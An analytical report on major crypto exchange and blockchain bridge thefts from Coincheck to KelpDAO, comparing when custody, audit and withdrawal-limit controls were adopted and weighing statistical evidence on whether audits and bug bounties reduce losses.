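On 26 January 2018, thieves took 523 million NEM tokens, worth $534 million, from the Tokyo exchange Coincheck. The tokens belonged to about 260,000 customers. Coincheck kept almost all of its NEM in one hot wallet, nine years after cold storage became possible and four years after Mt. Gox collapsed. Its executives told reporters that technical difficulties and a staff shortage had delayed the move to a cold wallet.

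Japan's registration law had been in force for almost ten months, but it let existing exchanges, including Coincheck, keep operating while the FSA considered their applications. As with Knight Capital and the market access rule, a binding rule existed on the day of the failure, but the firm lacked the protection the rule was meant to provide. Even full registration would not have been enough, because the law did not yet limit how much an exchange could keep online. Zaif was registered when thieves took about $60 million from its hot wallets in September 2018.

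The responses to Coincheck came in this order:

| Who acted | What they did | Time after the theft |
|---|---|---|
| FSA | Ordered Coincheck to improve its systems | 3 days |
| FSA | Penalised seven exchanges, suspending two of them for a month | 41 days |
| Coincheck | Repaid customers in yen from its own money | 45 days |
| Trade body | Capped hot-wallet holdings at 20% in rules for its members | 9 months |
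| Parliament | Passed tighter custody rules | 16 months |
| FSA | Began to enforce those rules | 27 months |

The registered exchanges founded the trade body after the theft, and the FSA recognised it as the industry's self-regulator in October 2018. A later law was much stricter than the trade body's cap. Since 1 May 2020, exchanges have had to keep at least 95% of customers' tokens offline and match the rest with tokens of their own, also held offline. An exchange that holds 1,000 bitcoins for customers may keep 50 of them online, but must hold another 50 of its own offline. This reserve grows with the business, and if thieves emptied the online wallet, the exchange could use it to repay everyone the same day.

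Regulation did not end large thefts in Japan. DMM Bitcoin lost about $308 million in May 2024, the largest single crypto theft of that year according to Fortune (2025). The attackers gained access to its transfers through an employee of its wallet software supplier. DMM's parent group paid for replacement bitcoins, so customers did not bear the loss, but the exchange never recovered and handed its accounts to a competitor in 2025.

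### FTX and the spread of proof of reserves

FTX, an exchange based in the Bahamas, failed because it had spent its customers' money. Somebody also took about $477 million from its wallets on 11 November 2022, the day it filed for bankruptcy, but that theft did not cause the collapse. FTX's terms of service promised that deposited tokens remained the customer's property. But its software allowed Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's founder also owned, to run a negative balance of billions of dollars. The judge who sentenced the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison in March 2024 put customers' losses at $8 billion. John Ray, who took over the company, told the bankruptcy court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

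Other exchanges acted before FTX filed for bankruptcy. On 8 November, the day FTX stopped paying withdrawals, Changpeng Zhao, then head of Binance, the largest exchange, called on all exchanges to publish proof of reserves. Binance published its main wallet addresses two days later and on 25 November, two weeks after the filing, let customers check their bitcoin balances. OKX, Crypto.com, KuCoin and Bybit published their own checks by the end of the year. No law required these disclosures, but the exchanges had a strong commercial motive because customers were withdrawing tokens from every exchange they did not trust. Proof of reserves also cost little and was ready to use.

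Proof-of-reserves reports spread quickly, but they were a weak control. Mazars, the accounting firm that had checked reserves for Binance, KuCoin and Crypto.com, suspended this work for crypto clients in mid-December, five weeks after FTX's bankruptcy. In March 2023 the US audit regulator warned investors that these reports are not audits and do not show whether an exchange can pay everything it owes. If FTX had published a simple total of its customers' balances, Alameda's negative balance would have made FTX's debts look billions of dollars smaller. Binance added a mathematical check against negative balances in February 2023.

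Regulators acted more slowly but asked for more. In January 2023, 73 days after FTX's bankruptcy, New York told its licensed firms how to keep customers' tokens separate to protect them if the firm became insolvent. A Texas law that took effect that September requires larger exchanges to keep customers' assets separate and report regularly on what they hold and owe. Proof of reserves has stayed voluntary in most other places.

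Japan required crypto exchanges to hold customers' assets separately because of Mt. Gox, and tightened the rule because of Coincheck. The rule later protected customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary, although FTX failed for a quite different reason. They could withdraw their assets from 21 February 2023, while customers of the main exchange waited until February 2025 for the first payments. The FSA had also ordered the subsidiary on 10 November 2022 to suspend business and keep its assets in Japan. It could order the assets to stay in the country only because FTX Japan also had a derivatives licence. Parliament did not extend that power to ordinary crypto exchanges until June 2025.

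### Bybit: several signatures on a false screen

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.46 billion from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai, by getting its staff to approve a transaction that gave the attackers control of a wallet. The Block's *From Bybit to GMX* (2026) describes the theft as the largest in crypto up to then. The attackers defeated the wallet's cold storage and multiple-signature requirement, two controls that Coincheck had not used for its NEM.

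Requiring several signatures helps only if the signers are unlikely to make the same mistake together. Suppose each of three signers has a 1% chance of approving a fraudulent transfer. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three approve it is one in a million, but if all three rely on the same display and an attacker has tampered with it, the chance is still about 1%. Bybit's signers relied on a common outside service to show them what they were approving, and they each lacked an independent way to work out what the transaction would actually do.

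The need for a check on what signers approve was public knowledge before the Bybit theft. In August 2016 a thief took almost 120,000 bitcoins, then worth about $71 million, from Bitfinex, whose multi-signature wallets relied on an outside company that co-signed withdrawals automatically. In July 2024 the Indian exchange WazirX lost about $235 million when its signers approved a transaction that differed from the one on their screens. Crystal Intelligence notes that the method matched the one used on Bybit seven months later. Bybit is therefore best classified as a case of a missing control. It was also a failure of multi-signature custody, although that control did what it was designed to do, which was to stop a thief with one stolen key.

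Bybit kept withdrawals open and borrowed tokens from other firms. On 24 February, three days after the theft, it announced that it had replaced the missing tokens, and Hacken, the security company that had been checking Bybit's reserves, confirmed this. Proof of reserves could not have prevented the theft, but it helped Bybit persuade customers that they did not need to rush to withdraw their funds. In June Bybit said that it had since undergone nine security audits and made about 50 changes, including closer supervision of its cold wallets.

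Hong Kong's securities regulator already required licensed exchanges to keep 98% of customers' tokens offline. On 15 August 2025, just under six months after the Bybit theft, it issued stricter standards for cold wallets, citing recent losses at platforms overseas. It did so before any Hong Kong exchange had suffered such a theft. The standards cover the use of outside wallet software, and the regulator also told exchanges to avoid running cold wallets through programs on a public blockchain, the method Bybit had used.

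The United States withdrew a control four weeks before the Bybit theft. In March 2022 the SEC's staff had told listed companies to record the tokens they held for customers as a liability, because of the risk of loss. The commission withdrew this guidance in January 2025, after banks complained that it made holding crypto too expensive. The withdrawal resembles the removal of Chicago's price limit before 1987 only in its timing, because Bybit was not a listed American company and an accounting entry would not have shown its signers what they were approving.

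### Binance's loss fund in 2019 and 2026

Binance set up the Secure Asset Fund for Users in 2018 to protect customers against hacks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Binance’s CZ Says Trust Wallet Will Refund $7M After Security Hack*. Binance announced the fund that July, five months after the theft from Coincheck, and began paying in a tenth of its trading fees.

Ten months later, in May 2019, hackers took 7,000 bitcoins, worth about $40 million. The hot wallet they emptied held about 2% of Binance's bitcoin, Carrier Management (2019) reported. Cold storage kept the loss small, and the fund covered it in full. Binance had adopted both controls voluntarily before the theft. Its checks on withdrawals failed. Zhao promised "significant changes" to these and to the login system within days, according to CryptoSlate's *Security update from Binance CEO, following $40 million exchange hack*.

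On 29 October 2026, attackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes, apparently after getting into its withdrawal system through an engineer's laptop. It was the largest crypto theft on record, more than four times the Bybit loss. Binance's fund held about $1 billion, less than a sixth of what was stolen. Binance decided to use half of the fund and cover most of the remaining loss with company money, according to The Straits Times' *Binance resumes bitcoin, ether withdrawals after covering bulk of stolen US$6.3 billion* (2026). By 1 November it had replaced 95% of the stolen tokens. Customers got their money back because Binance was rich, and a less profitable exchange with the same fund could have failed.

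Like the NYSE's fixed point triggers, the fund's target stayed the same while the market grew. Binance had aimed to keep the fund at about $1 billion since 2022, but the customer assets it held had reached $162.8 billion by its 2025 annual report, so the fund was worth about 0.6% of what it protected. The fund was also held in bitcoin, whose price tends to fall on news of a large theft, just when the fund has to pay out.

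Japan's rule would have handled this part of the problem better, because Binance would have had to match the customers' tokens it kept online with an equal amount of its own tokens offline, enough to immediately replace everything stolen. The rule's 5% limit on customers' tokens kept online might not have made the theft any smaller, since at Binance's size it would have allowed about $8 billion, more than the thieves took. Without such a reserve, Binance froze withdrawals. It restored them for bitcoin and some other tokens after three days, but did not lift the freeze completely until 27 November, according to *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (Cabral, 2026).

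Other companies limited the damage by freezing stolen funds. Tether and Circle, which issue stablecoins (tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar), can freeze them at any address. Binance said that about $3 billion in total was frozen within hours. This protection depends heavily on what thieves take and how fast they exchange it. When Bitget lost $387.5 million on 24 September 2026, Tether and Circle froze only $318,000, according to White, in *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals*. Bitget's attackers had also sent false withdrawal commands from inside the exchange's systems, so Binance had five weeks' warning of the general danger, though perhaps not of the details.

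Official responses to the Binance theft have so far been mostly statements. The day after the theft, the head of the American futures regulator said it supported his effort to write rules for crypto (Combs, 2026, *US CFTC boss says Binance hack 'proves his point'*). By 2 November, customers had withdrawn $5 billion and a regulator in the United Arab Emirates was working with the exchange (Popowicz, 2026, *UAE regulator working with Binance after crypto heist*). PYMNTS reported on 3 November that crypto companies were still pressing Washington for looser rules (*Crypto Lobbies for Looser Rules as Stolen Billions Disappear*, 2026). Japan took 16 months to legislate after the Coincheck theft, so five weeks without new rules is no evidence that they will not come.

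### The dates for each control

The table dates a law's adoption from the day parliament or the regulator approved it.

| Control | Hazard publicly known | Failure | Adopted | Binding | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and separate customer assets (Japan) | June 2011 | February 2014 (Mt. Gox) | 25 May 2016 | 1 April 2017 | +27 months |
| Full backing of customers' tokens (New York) | By August 2013 | February 2014 (Mt. Gox) | 3 June 2015 | 24 June 2015 | +15 months, but −7 years for FTX, which it did not bind |
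| Limits on hot wallets (Japan) | By February 2014 | 26 January 2018 (Coincheck) | October 2018 by the trade body, May 2019 by law | 1 May 2020 | +9 months |
| Proof of reserves | By February 2014 | 11 November 2022 (FTX) | March 2014 at Kraken, 25 November 2022 at Binance | September 2023 in Texas, voluntary in most places | −8 years at Kraken, +2 weeks at Binance |
| Loss fund (Binance) | By February 2014 | 7 May 2019 | July 2018 | Never | −10 months |
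| The same fund in a larger theft | By February 2014 | 29 October 2026 | July 2018 | Never | −8 years, but far too small |
| Multi-signature cold wallet (Bybit) | By February 2014 | 21 February 2025 | Before the theft | Not established | Negative, but defeated |
| Stricter cold-wallet standards (Hong Kong) | July 2024 | 21 February 2025 (Bybit) | 15 August 2025 | 15 August 2025 | +6 months |

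## Blockchain bridges: audits before the thefts, and weaknesses repeated after them

Audits were common in crypto before thieves took large sums from bridges. In June 2016, a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and took tokens worth about $60 million. A security firm had reviewed the fund's code that spring. The theft made the danger of flawed code public, and over the next five years auditing firms such as Quantstamp and OpenZeppelin built businesses on reviewing such code. The first very large bridge theft came in August 2021, when a hacker took $611 million from Poly Network and then returned nearly all of it.

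Audits therefore did not simply come after the exploits. Three thefts in 2022 had different causes: a bug at Wormhole, stolen keys at Ronin, and a change to Nomad's code after its audit had begun.

### Wormhole: a bug that got past the auditors

Wormhole moved tokens between Ethereum, Solana and several other blockchains. Its operators, called guardians, signed a message for each deposit, and a program on the receiving chain was supposed to check their signatures before creating stand-in tokens.

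On 2 February 2022 an attacker gave the program on Solana a forged record of a completed signature check. The program did not test whether the record was genuine, so it created 120,000 units of stand-in ether, worth about $320 million, with no deposit behind them. *Lessons Not Learned*, a study of 72 bridge hacks by Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), reports that the guardians' keys were not compromised.

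The security firm Neodyme had audited Wormhole's programs, including those on Solana, but missed the bug. Its report was dated the month before the theft. Wormhole's developers had written a fix and posted it to their public code repository hours before the theft, but they had not yet installed it on the blockchain. Publishing the fix may have pointed the thief to the flaw.

Jump Crypto, the trading firm behind Wormhole's developers, replaced the missing ether the next day, so users lost nothing. Wormhole offered up to $10 million to anyone who reported a serious flaw. A researcher reported one on 24 February, 22 days after the theft, and Wormhole paid the full $10 million. Ahmadvand and colleagues list this flaw as a separate incident with no loss. Wormhole later set a daily limit on the value that could leave each blockchain without a delay.

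### Ronin: five keys out of nine

The Ronin bridge served players of *Axie Infinity*, a video game made by Sky Mavis. It released tokens when five of its nine validators signed, and Sky Mavis held the keys to four of them. In November 2021 the organisation that held a fifth key let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf, to cope with a rush of new players. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so anyone who broke into Sky Mavis's systems could still get the five signatures needed to release tokens.

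Attackers emptied the bridge on 23 March 2022, after what Blockworks' *Nomad Token Bridge Raided for $190M in ‘Frenzied Free-For-All’* describes as a months-long phishing campaign. Ahmadvand and colleagues put the loss at $540 million and Blockworks at about $625 million. The price of ether rose in the six days before Sky Mavis noticed the theft, which probably explains most of the gap.

The program released tokens on five valid signatures, as designed, so there was no bug for a code audit to find. A review of who controlled the keys might have caught the leftover permission, but that is a separate service from a code audit.

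Within days, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight signatures out of nine. It reopened the bridge on 28 June, three months after the first theft, with new limits on withdrawals and after two outside firms had audited the new version. The limits reduced the losses from a second failure two years later. On 6 August 2024, a faulty upgrade let outsiders withdraw tokens without valid approval. They took about $12 million, the most the bridge would release in a single transaction, out of the roughly $850 million it held.

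Harmony did not apply the lessons of the Ronin theft in time to protect its Horizon bridge. On 23 June 2022, three months after that theft, attackers took $100 million from the bridge. It required only two of four signatures to release tokens, and anyone could have read that threshold on the blockchain.

### Nomad: the code changed after the audit began

Nomad advertised itself as "security-first". Its bridge kept a list of approved codes, each standing for a batch of messages from another blockchain, and paid out only on messages from an approved batch. If nobody had proved that a message belonged to any batch, the program gave it the code zero. An older setting already marked zero as approved, so when an upgrade on 21 June 2022 changed how the check worked, any new message passed.

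The first thief found this out on 1 August, 41 days later. Others could join in without technical skill by copying a successful transaction and putting in their own address. Hundreds of wallets were involved. *The Nomad Bridge Hack* (Behnke, 2022) reports that the bridge's balance fell from $190.7 million to $1,794 within hours.

Nomad had paid Quantstamp for an audit, which was under way that June. In *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack*, Tong compared the reviewed version of one critical file, Replica.sol, with the version running on the blockchain. By that measure, only 18.6% of the running code had been audited. Tong works for Zellic, a firm that sells audits and was promoting a new tool for finding unaudited code, so the number needs checking.

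Neither Nomad nor the auditor, Quantstamp, confirms the percentage, but both accounts support the claim that the deployed code differed from the code reviewed. Tong reports Quantstamp's statement that the faulty code arrived after the audit had begun. Nomad's post-mortem traced the bug to the 21 June upgrade, according to Behnke. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged in its complaint *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc* that Nomad introduced the code in response to a security audit and did not test it adequately. The 18.6% is one vendor's measurement of how far the file had changed from the reviewed version. Such a comparison can count a lightly edited line as unaudited, so the auditors may have seen code resembling some of the other 81.4%.

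The FTC's version reflects worse on audits than Tong's does. If Nomad changed the code because of the audit and nobody reviewed the change, the audit helped cause the bug. *Nomad Bridge*, Rekt's account of the theft, quotes the auditors' June report, in which they wrote that Nomad had "misunderstood the issue" in one finding, QSP-19. That finding, about proofs built on an empty entry, was close to the flaw that allowed the theft, but acting on it might not have prevented the theft.

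In a list of the 20 largest crypto hacks, Tong counts 15 projects as unaudited, including Nomad, which had bought an audit. Any comparison of attack rates between audited and unaudited projects therefore depends on how the researcher classifies such cases.

Nomad also lacked a way to stop the theft once it started. On one of its own marketing pages, the company had mocked the "absurdity of letting $100M exit in one transaction without any circuit breakers", and a senior engineer had suggested building them. According to the FTC, Nomad never did. The company learned of the attack from a social media user, and its lead engineers at first debated whether the screenshots were fake. The response depended on an engineer on a plane, who sent pieces of code to a colleague by chat. By the time they shut the bridge, it was empty. These are a regulator's allegations, and Nomad settled the case, but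 the marketing page at least shows that the company understood the purpose of circuit breakers before the theft.

Users lost more than $100 million after recoveries. In *Nomad* (2022), a member of the team, Odysseus, later urged other developers to test upgrades against the live state of the blockchain and to rehearse emergencies. Crowdfund Insider's *FTC to Require Illusory Systems to Return Funds Stolen by Hackers* (2025) reported the regulator's settlement in December 2025, 40 months after the theft. The proposed order would bind only Nomad. Under the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, the company would have to run a security programme, have an outsider assess it at the start and then every two years for ten years, and return the recovered money to users.

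### What failed in 72 bridge hacks

Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand looked for the same distinctions across the whole market. They collected 72 incidents from June 2021 to July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion before recoveries. Seven were near misses, in which somebody found a flaw or stopped an attack before anyone lost money. For each incident, they asked whether the bridge's code had worked as its developers intended. If it had not, they recorded a code bug; otherwise, they recorded what they call a failure of "security posture", which is a set-up failure in the sense used here.

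| What failed | Incidents, 2021–2022 | Incidents, 2023 to July 2026 | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers gained enough signers' keys | 3 | 8 | $1,095 million |
| Signers approved a forged event | 3 | 4 | $318 million |
| Somebody stole or misused an administrator's key | 2 | 8 | $176 million |
| Attackers hijacked the bridge's website | 1 | 0 | $0.2 million |
| Code bug | 18 | 25 | $1,933 million |

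Set-up failures accounted for 88% of the money lost since 2023, but only 20 of the 45 incidents. Ahmadvand and colleagues tested whether a few large thefts distorted the 88% figure, and found that it falls to 82% without the largest recent theft, from KelpDAO. If they instead count failures in software that runs outside the blockchain as code bugs, the share is 87%.

The losses from code bugs changed just as much. They came to about $1.8 billion before 2023, while the 25 bugs since then cost roughly $120 million in total, and none cost more than about $14 million. Audits may have improved, or bridge builders may have started using them properly. Attackers may also have moved to keys and settings because these were easier targets, or the bridges with bugs may have been small. The catalogue includes only bridges that were attacked, so it cannot separate these explanations.

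All 20 set-up failures since 2023 were of a kind that had already occurred by 2022. At Multichain, which lost $126 million in July 2023, one person's cloud account held all the pieces of the signing key, so that account alone was enough to sign, although the system was meant to require several parties. In July 2026 attackers used a single internal control system to obtain five of the AFX Trade bridge's seven validator keys and took $24 million. Ronin's builders had made much the same mistake four years earlier.

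"All 20" is less striking than it sounds, however, because there are only four kinds and they are broad. Stealing enough keys to approve a payment is the obvious way to rob any system that relies on signatures, so a repeat does not show that an operator ignored a specific warning. The individual cases are better evidence. Multichain and AFX Trade both put supposedly separate keys under common control after the Ronin theft had publicly shown the danger of doing so.

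Outsiders could have seen most of these weaknesses. For each of the 29 set-up failures, the researchers read the bridge's settings as recorded on the blockchain before the attack. The dangerous setting was visible in 21 of them, which account for $1.34 billion of the $1.59 billion lost to set-up failures. In the other eight, the weakness was outside the blockchain. The bridge's software accepted fake events in five, a single operator kept the signing keys in one place in two, and attackers hijacked the website in one.

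The hazard was therefore public for the 21, since anyone with the right tools could have identified the particular bridge at risk. But the researchers built their checks from the same hacks, so they knew which weakness to look for. They acknowledge that they cannot show that a bad score predicts a theft without a comparison group of bridges that were never robbed. Many bridges may have the same weak settings and never be robbed.

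### A modelled 105-fold cut in losses

The same study estimates how much a full set of controls would have saved. The researchers encoded each hack as a list of events and replayed it with different defences switched on. Two of these defences, a withdrawal limit and an emergency stop, work against any attack, even an unforeseen one. The limit restricts how much can leave the bridge in a given period, and the stop halts all releases.

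A bridge can limit theft by capping withdrawals at an allowance *C*, which refills at a rate *r*. If its operators take a time *t* to stop the bridge and the attacker cannot switch off the limit, the loss is at most *C* + *rt* or the value at risk, *V*, whichever is smaller. Ahmadvand and colleagues assume an allowance of $1 million, a refill of $1 million a day and a stop after one hour. The allowance refills by about $0.04 million in that hour, so a theft through the bridge's own programs cannot exceed about $1.04 million. On these assumptions, Ronin's loss falls from $540 million to about $1.04 million.

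The headline result comes from treating the two groups of hacks differently. For the 29 set-up failures, the study applied every control in the scheme, including independent signers and a 48-hour delay on changes by administrators. These controls completely stopped all but one, a hijacked website where users sent their money straight to the thief. For the 36 code bugs it replayed, the study applied only the limit, the stop and the delay, which reduced their total cost to $33 million. Losses across the catalogue fell from $3.52 billion to $33 million, a 105-fold cut.

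Much of that result follows from the assumptions. The researchers designed the controls around known hacks and then found that they stopped those hacks, which is little evidence that they would stop the next one. The limit is also severe. At $1 million a day, honest users of a bridge holding $540 million would need about a year and a half to withdraw all their money, and the model does not account for the harm of that delay. With a limit of $5 million and a stop after a day, the reduction falls to 18-fold. Nomad's engineers, who were debating whether the screenshots were genuine, would have struggled to meet a one-hour deadline.

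An 18-fold cut is still very large, and most of it comes from the limit and the stop, which work without anyone having to guess the next method of attack. Under the original assumptions, the limit, the stop and the delay reduce losses 29-fold when applied to every hack without the other controls. Ronin's experience in 2024 is a real example of the same mechanism.

All three researchers work for the Monad Foundation, which supports the Monad blockchain, and built a tool that applies their scheme to the bridges serving it. They have an interest in showing that the tool measures something important, but they also published the tests that weaken their headline figure, including the 18-fold result.

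### KelpDAO: one verifier was enough

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by deposits of ether. Its bridge ran on LayerZero, a messaging system that lets each application choose which services, called verifiers, confirm what happened on another blockchain. An application can require several verifiers to agree, but KelpDAO's bridge required only one, run by the company LayerZero Labs.

The attack took six weeks to prepare, according to LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026):

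| Date | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| 6 March 2026 | Tricked a LayerZero Labs developer into downloading malicious software |
| 30 March to 16 April | Explored the company's cloud systems with the developer's login sessions |
| 16 to 18 April | Altered two internal servers that told the verifier what was happening on the source blockchain |
| 18 April, 16:30 UTC | Flooded outside servers with traffic, so that the verifier relied on the two altered ones |
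| 18 April, 17:35 UTC | Used a forged message to release 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million |

The altered servers gave false answers to the verifier and true ones to the company's monitoring tools. The verifier then signed a message about a transfer that had never happened, though nobody had stolen its signing keys. Investigators hired by LayerZero Labs blamed the North Korean hacking group behind the Bybit theft, in which a false display had also led staff to approve a transaction.

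KelpDAO says it paused its programs in time to block two more forged transfers worth over $100 million (yyctrader, *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*). The harm still spread beyond its customers. Aave, a lending service that had accepted rsETH as security for loans, faced an estimated $124 million to $230 million of bad debt (The Block, *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*, 2026).

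Auditors had repeatedly examined this type of bridge and found nothing that would have prevented the theft, because the code was sound. ChainSecurity's *LayerZero OFTOApp Audit*, which reviewed the standard code for such tokens, had warned that their security also relied on LayerZero's underlying components. The number of verifiers was a setting that KelpDAO could change after any audit, and one key controlled the account that could change it. *Lessons From KelpDAO Hack*, by the auditing firm OpenZeppelin, distinguished code risk from operational risk and argued that reviewing only the code leaves a project exposed.

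KelpDAO's reliance on a single verifier was common. About 47% of roughly 2,665 active LayerZero application contracts required only one verifier at the time, according to an analysis on the data service Dune that KelpDAO cited. Another 45% required two, and only about 5% required three or more. The analysis counts contracts, so it does not show how much money depended on a single verifier. It does show that many applications did not require a second verifier even though they had the option.

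LayerZero and KelpDAO disagreed about who had chosen the setting. The day after the theft, LayerZero wrote in its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) that KelpDAO had picked a single verifier against its express recommendation. KelpDAO replied on 20 April that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default. It added that LayerZero had never specifically recommended changing it in the communications channel the two teams had had open since January 2024, according to Unchained's *Kelp DAO Disputes LayerZero's Account of the $290 Million Exploit*. In May KelpDAO published screenshots that appeared to show a LayerZero employee approving the arrangement.

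LayerZero replied that its defaults used several verifiers on almost all routes. It told CoinDesk (2026) that the templates showing only one pointed to a dummy verifier, which rejects every message until the developer chooses real ones. It also maintained that KelpDAO had started with more than one verifier and manually reduced the number. Its report of 18 May specified a change from two required verifiers to one. An outside researcher known as Banteg could not prove which configuration KelpDAO had originally used, but observed that LayerZero's default was the same one LayerZero had criticised, according to Unchained's *Kelp DAO Claims LayerZero Approved the Setup It Blamed*.

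The firms' accounts of the default conflict, but both could be right about the approval. KelpDAO may have removed the second verifier, and a LayerZero employee may have told it that this was fine. If LayerZero describes the change accurately, KelpDAO gave up a suitable control before the disaster, as the Chicago exchange did when it dropped its price limit in 1983.

LayerZero could have prevented the theft, whatever KelpDAO chose, by refusing to let its verifier act alone. Its policy had been to sign for any configuration a customer picked, and it announced a reversal of that policy on 19 April, one day after the theft. On 8 May LayerZero (2026) admitted that it had been a mistake to let its verifier act alone for high-value transfers. It also began moving its defaults to five verifiers, or three where no more were available.

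The one-day lag suggests that technical difficulty had not held back the refusal. The main obstacle was probably commercial, since a supplier that refuses a customer's settings may lose the customer. After the theft, commercial pressure favored refusal, as KelpDAO moved to a competitor, Chainlink, and another project, Solv, announced that it would move more than $700 million of tokens off LayerZero. The new policy still leaves a gap, because an application can rely on one verifier as long as another company operates it.

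### The dates for each control

The controls below remained voluntary for these bridges, apart from the order the FTC proposed for Nomad. LayerZero's refusal is a supplier's condition, not a legal rule.

| Control | Hazard publicly known | Failure | Adopted | Binding | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit (Wormhole) | June 2016 | 2 February 2022 | By January 2022 | No | Negative, but the audit missed the bug |
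| Code audit (Nomad) | June 2016 | 1 August 2022 | June 2022 | No | −2 months, but the code then changed |
| Security programme with outside assessments (Nomad) | By January 2022 | 1 August 2022 | Settlement reported in December 2025 | Proposed for Nomad only | +40 months |
| Higher signing threshold (Ronin) | By August 2016 | 23 March 2022 | Within days of the discovery on 29 March 2022 | No | About +1 week |
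| More than one verifier (KelpDAO) | By March 2022 | 18 April 2026 | Before the theft, then removed, by LayerZero's account | No | Negative, but absent on the day |
| Refusal to act as sole verifier (LayerZero) | By March 2022 | 18 April 2026 | 19 April 2026 | Condition of LayerZero's service | +1 day |
| Withdrawal limits (Ronin) | By August 2021 | 23 March 2022 | 28 June 2022 | No | +3 months |
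| The same limits in a later failure (Ronin) | By August 2021 | 6 August 2024 | 28 June 2022 | No | −25 months, and they held |

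## Do the controls reduce losses? Statistical comparisons

How much a delay matters depends on whether the control works. If audits or trading halts prevent nothing, a firm that adopts one two years late loses nothing by waiting and saves two years of fees. The expected cost of a year's delay is roughly the chance of a failure in that year, times the loss it would cause, times the share of that loss the control would have prevented, minus the cost of running the control. Case histories provide dates and losses, but estimating the share prevented requires statistical comparisons.

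A control that firms adopt in a hurry may prevent a small share of losses. A firm that acts within weeks of a disaster may pick a control that fits that disaster, but the next failure may have a different cause.

### A fourfold difference between audited and unaudited projects

The simplest comparison strongly favours audits. In *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) examined 776 projects in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain offer services such as lending and trading. By 30 April 2022, attackers had hit 23 of the 563 audited projects (4.09%) and 33 of the 213 unaudited ones (15.49%), a rate 3.8 times as high. The researchers concluded that an audit can cut the probability of an attack by a factor of four, but called this a rough approximation because it rests on only 56 attacked projects. Chance is still an unlikely explanation,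 since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.3 to 6.3.

Some analysts already treat the link between audits and safety as settled. *ASRI* (2026), an index of risk in crypto markets, uses the share of projects without an audit as its only measure of danger from faulty code, citing a "strong correlation" between missing audits and attacks. Zhou's figures would give a score of 27 out of 100. The score would fall to zero if every project bought the cheapest audit, regardless of what the auditor checked.

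The ratio of 3.8 measures the effect of audits only if the two groups of projects were otherwise alike. Part of the difference may arise because teams that buy audits are also more careful in other ways. Statisticians call it confounding when something else affects both who adopts a control and who suffers a loss.

Project size is another possible confounder. It could bias the comparison in either direction, because a large project can afford an audit but also attracts more thieves. *A Framework for Digital Asset Risks with Insurance Applications* (2024) reports that larger projects were less likely to lose everything in an attack, and suggests audits as one of several possible reasons. Size is hard to adjust for because the data are incomplete. Of the study's 540 records, 336 had no figure for the project's size and another 23 gave it as zero.

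A project's age and the timing of its audit also affect the comparison. Zhou and colleagues took their list of audits from databases on 20 June 2022, seven weeks after the last attack they counted. A project that lost money in 2021 and then bought its first audit would count as both audited and attacked, which would make audits look worse than they are. If that had happened to 5 of the 23 attacked projects listed as audited, the correct figures would be 18 attacks on 558 audited projects and 38 on 218 unaudited ones, so the attack rate would be 5.4 times as high among unaudited projects. A project that planned an audit but collapsed after an early theft would count as unaudited, which could make audits look better than they are.

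### Allowing for who buys audits

*Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) addresses several of these problems and uses a larger sample of 4,108 projects launched between January 2020 and January 2025. Its main comparison counts only audits done before launch, so audits bought after a theft could not distort the result. About 46% of the projects had a pre-launch audit. Of all the projects, about 4% were hacked within six months of launch, the period in which nearly 80% of all the hacks occurred.

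Riskier projects bought more audits. An oracle, a service that feeds outside data such as prices into a program, gives attackers another way in. Projects with an oracle were about 16 percentage points more likely to have an audit.

Even after adjusting for features like this, Landsman and colleagues found that audited projects had about 36% higher odds of a hack than unaudited ones, the opposite of Zhou's result. They compare this to high-crime districts having more police stations, although the police do not cause the crime. When they matched audited projects with unaudited ones that looked similar at launch, the difference shrank to 16%, which could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from an 18% cut in the odds to a 62% increase. If the matching worked, a fourfold benefit from an ordinary pre-launch audit is very unlikely.

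Matching can't account for what researchers can't observe, such as a team's private worries about its code. Landsman and colleagues therefore also looked for an event that pushed some projects to buy audits for reasons unrelated to their own risk. In August 2022, the FBI advised investors to check whether a project had had an independent audit. The share of audited projects then rose by about 11 percentage points among those run by token-holder votes, relative to other projects. If audits worked, hacks at those projects should have fallen. The researchers found no reliable change, but the standard error was four times the estimate, so the test could have missed a large benefit or a large harm.

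The average effect of audits can hide differences between auditors, and some of the study's tests suggest that "top-tier" auditors, meaning the three with the largest recent market share, reduce hacks. One of these tests relies on the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which let teams with a public code repository check more of their own code. Those teams became 17 percentage points less likely to hire a top-tier auditor, and the test attributes any later difference in how often they were hacked to that choice. But ChatGPT may also have helped thieves read the same public code, in which case the test would overstate the danger of going without a top-tier auditor. Another method, which corrected for differences between projects that buy audits and those that don't, found no reliable difference between top-tier and other auditors. The paper also reports that top-tier audits reduced the size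 of losses, but in its table for the ChatGPT test that estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The results for bug bounties, the rewards that Wormhole and others pay to outsiders who report flaws, are more consistent but hard to believe in full. Projects with a bounty programme were about 0.4 percentage points less likely to be hacked. After correcting for which projects start such programmes, the researchers estimated a reduction of 28 percentage points over six months. The true average effect cannot be that large, because only 4% of projects suffered a hack in their first six months.

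So a project that launched without an ordinary audit may have given up very little protection. A project without a thorough audit, or without a bounty programme, may have given up more, but the evidence for that is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

### What the auditors were not asked to check

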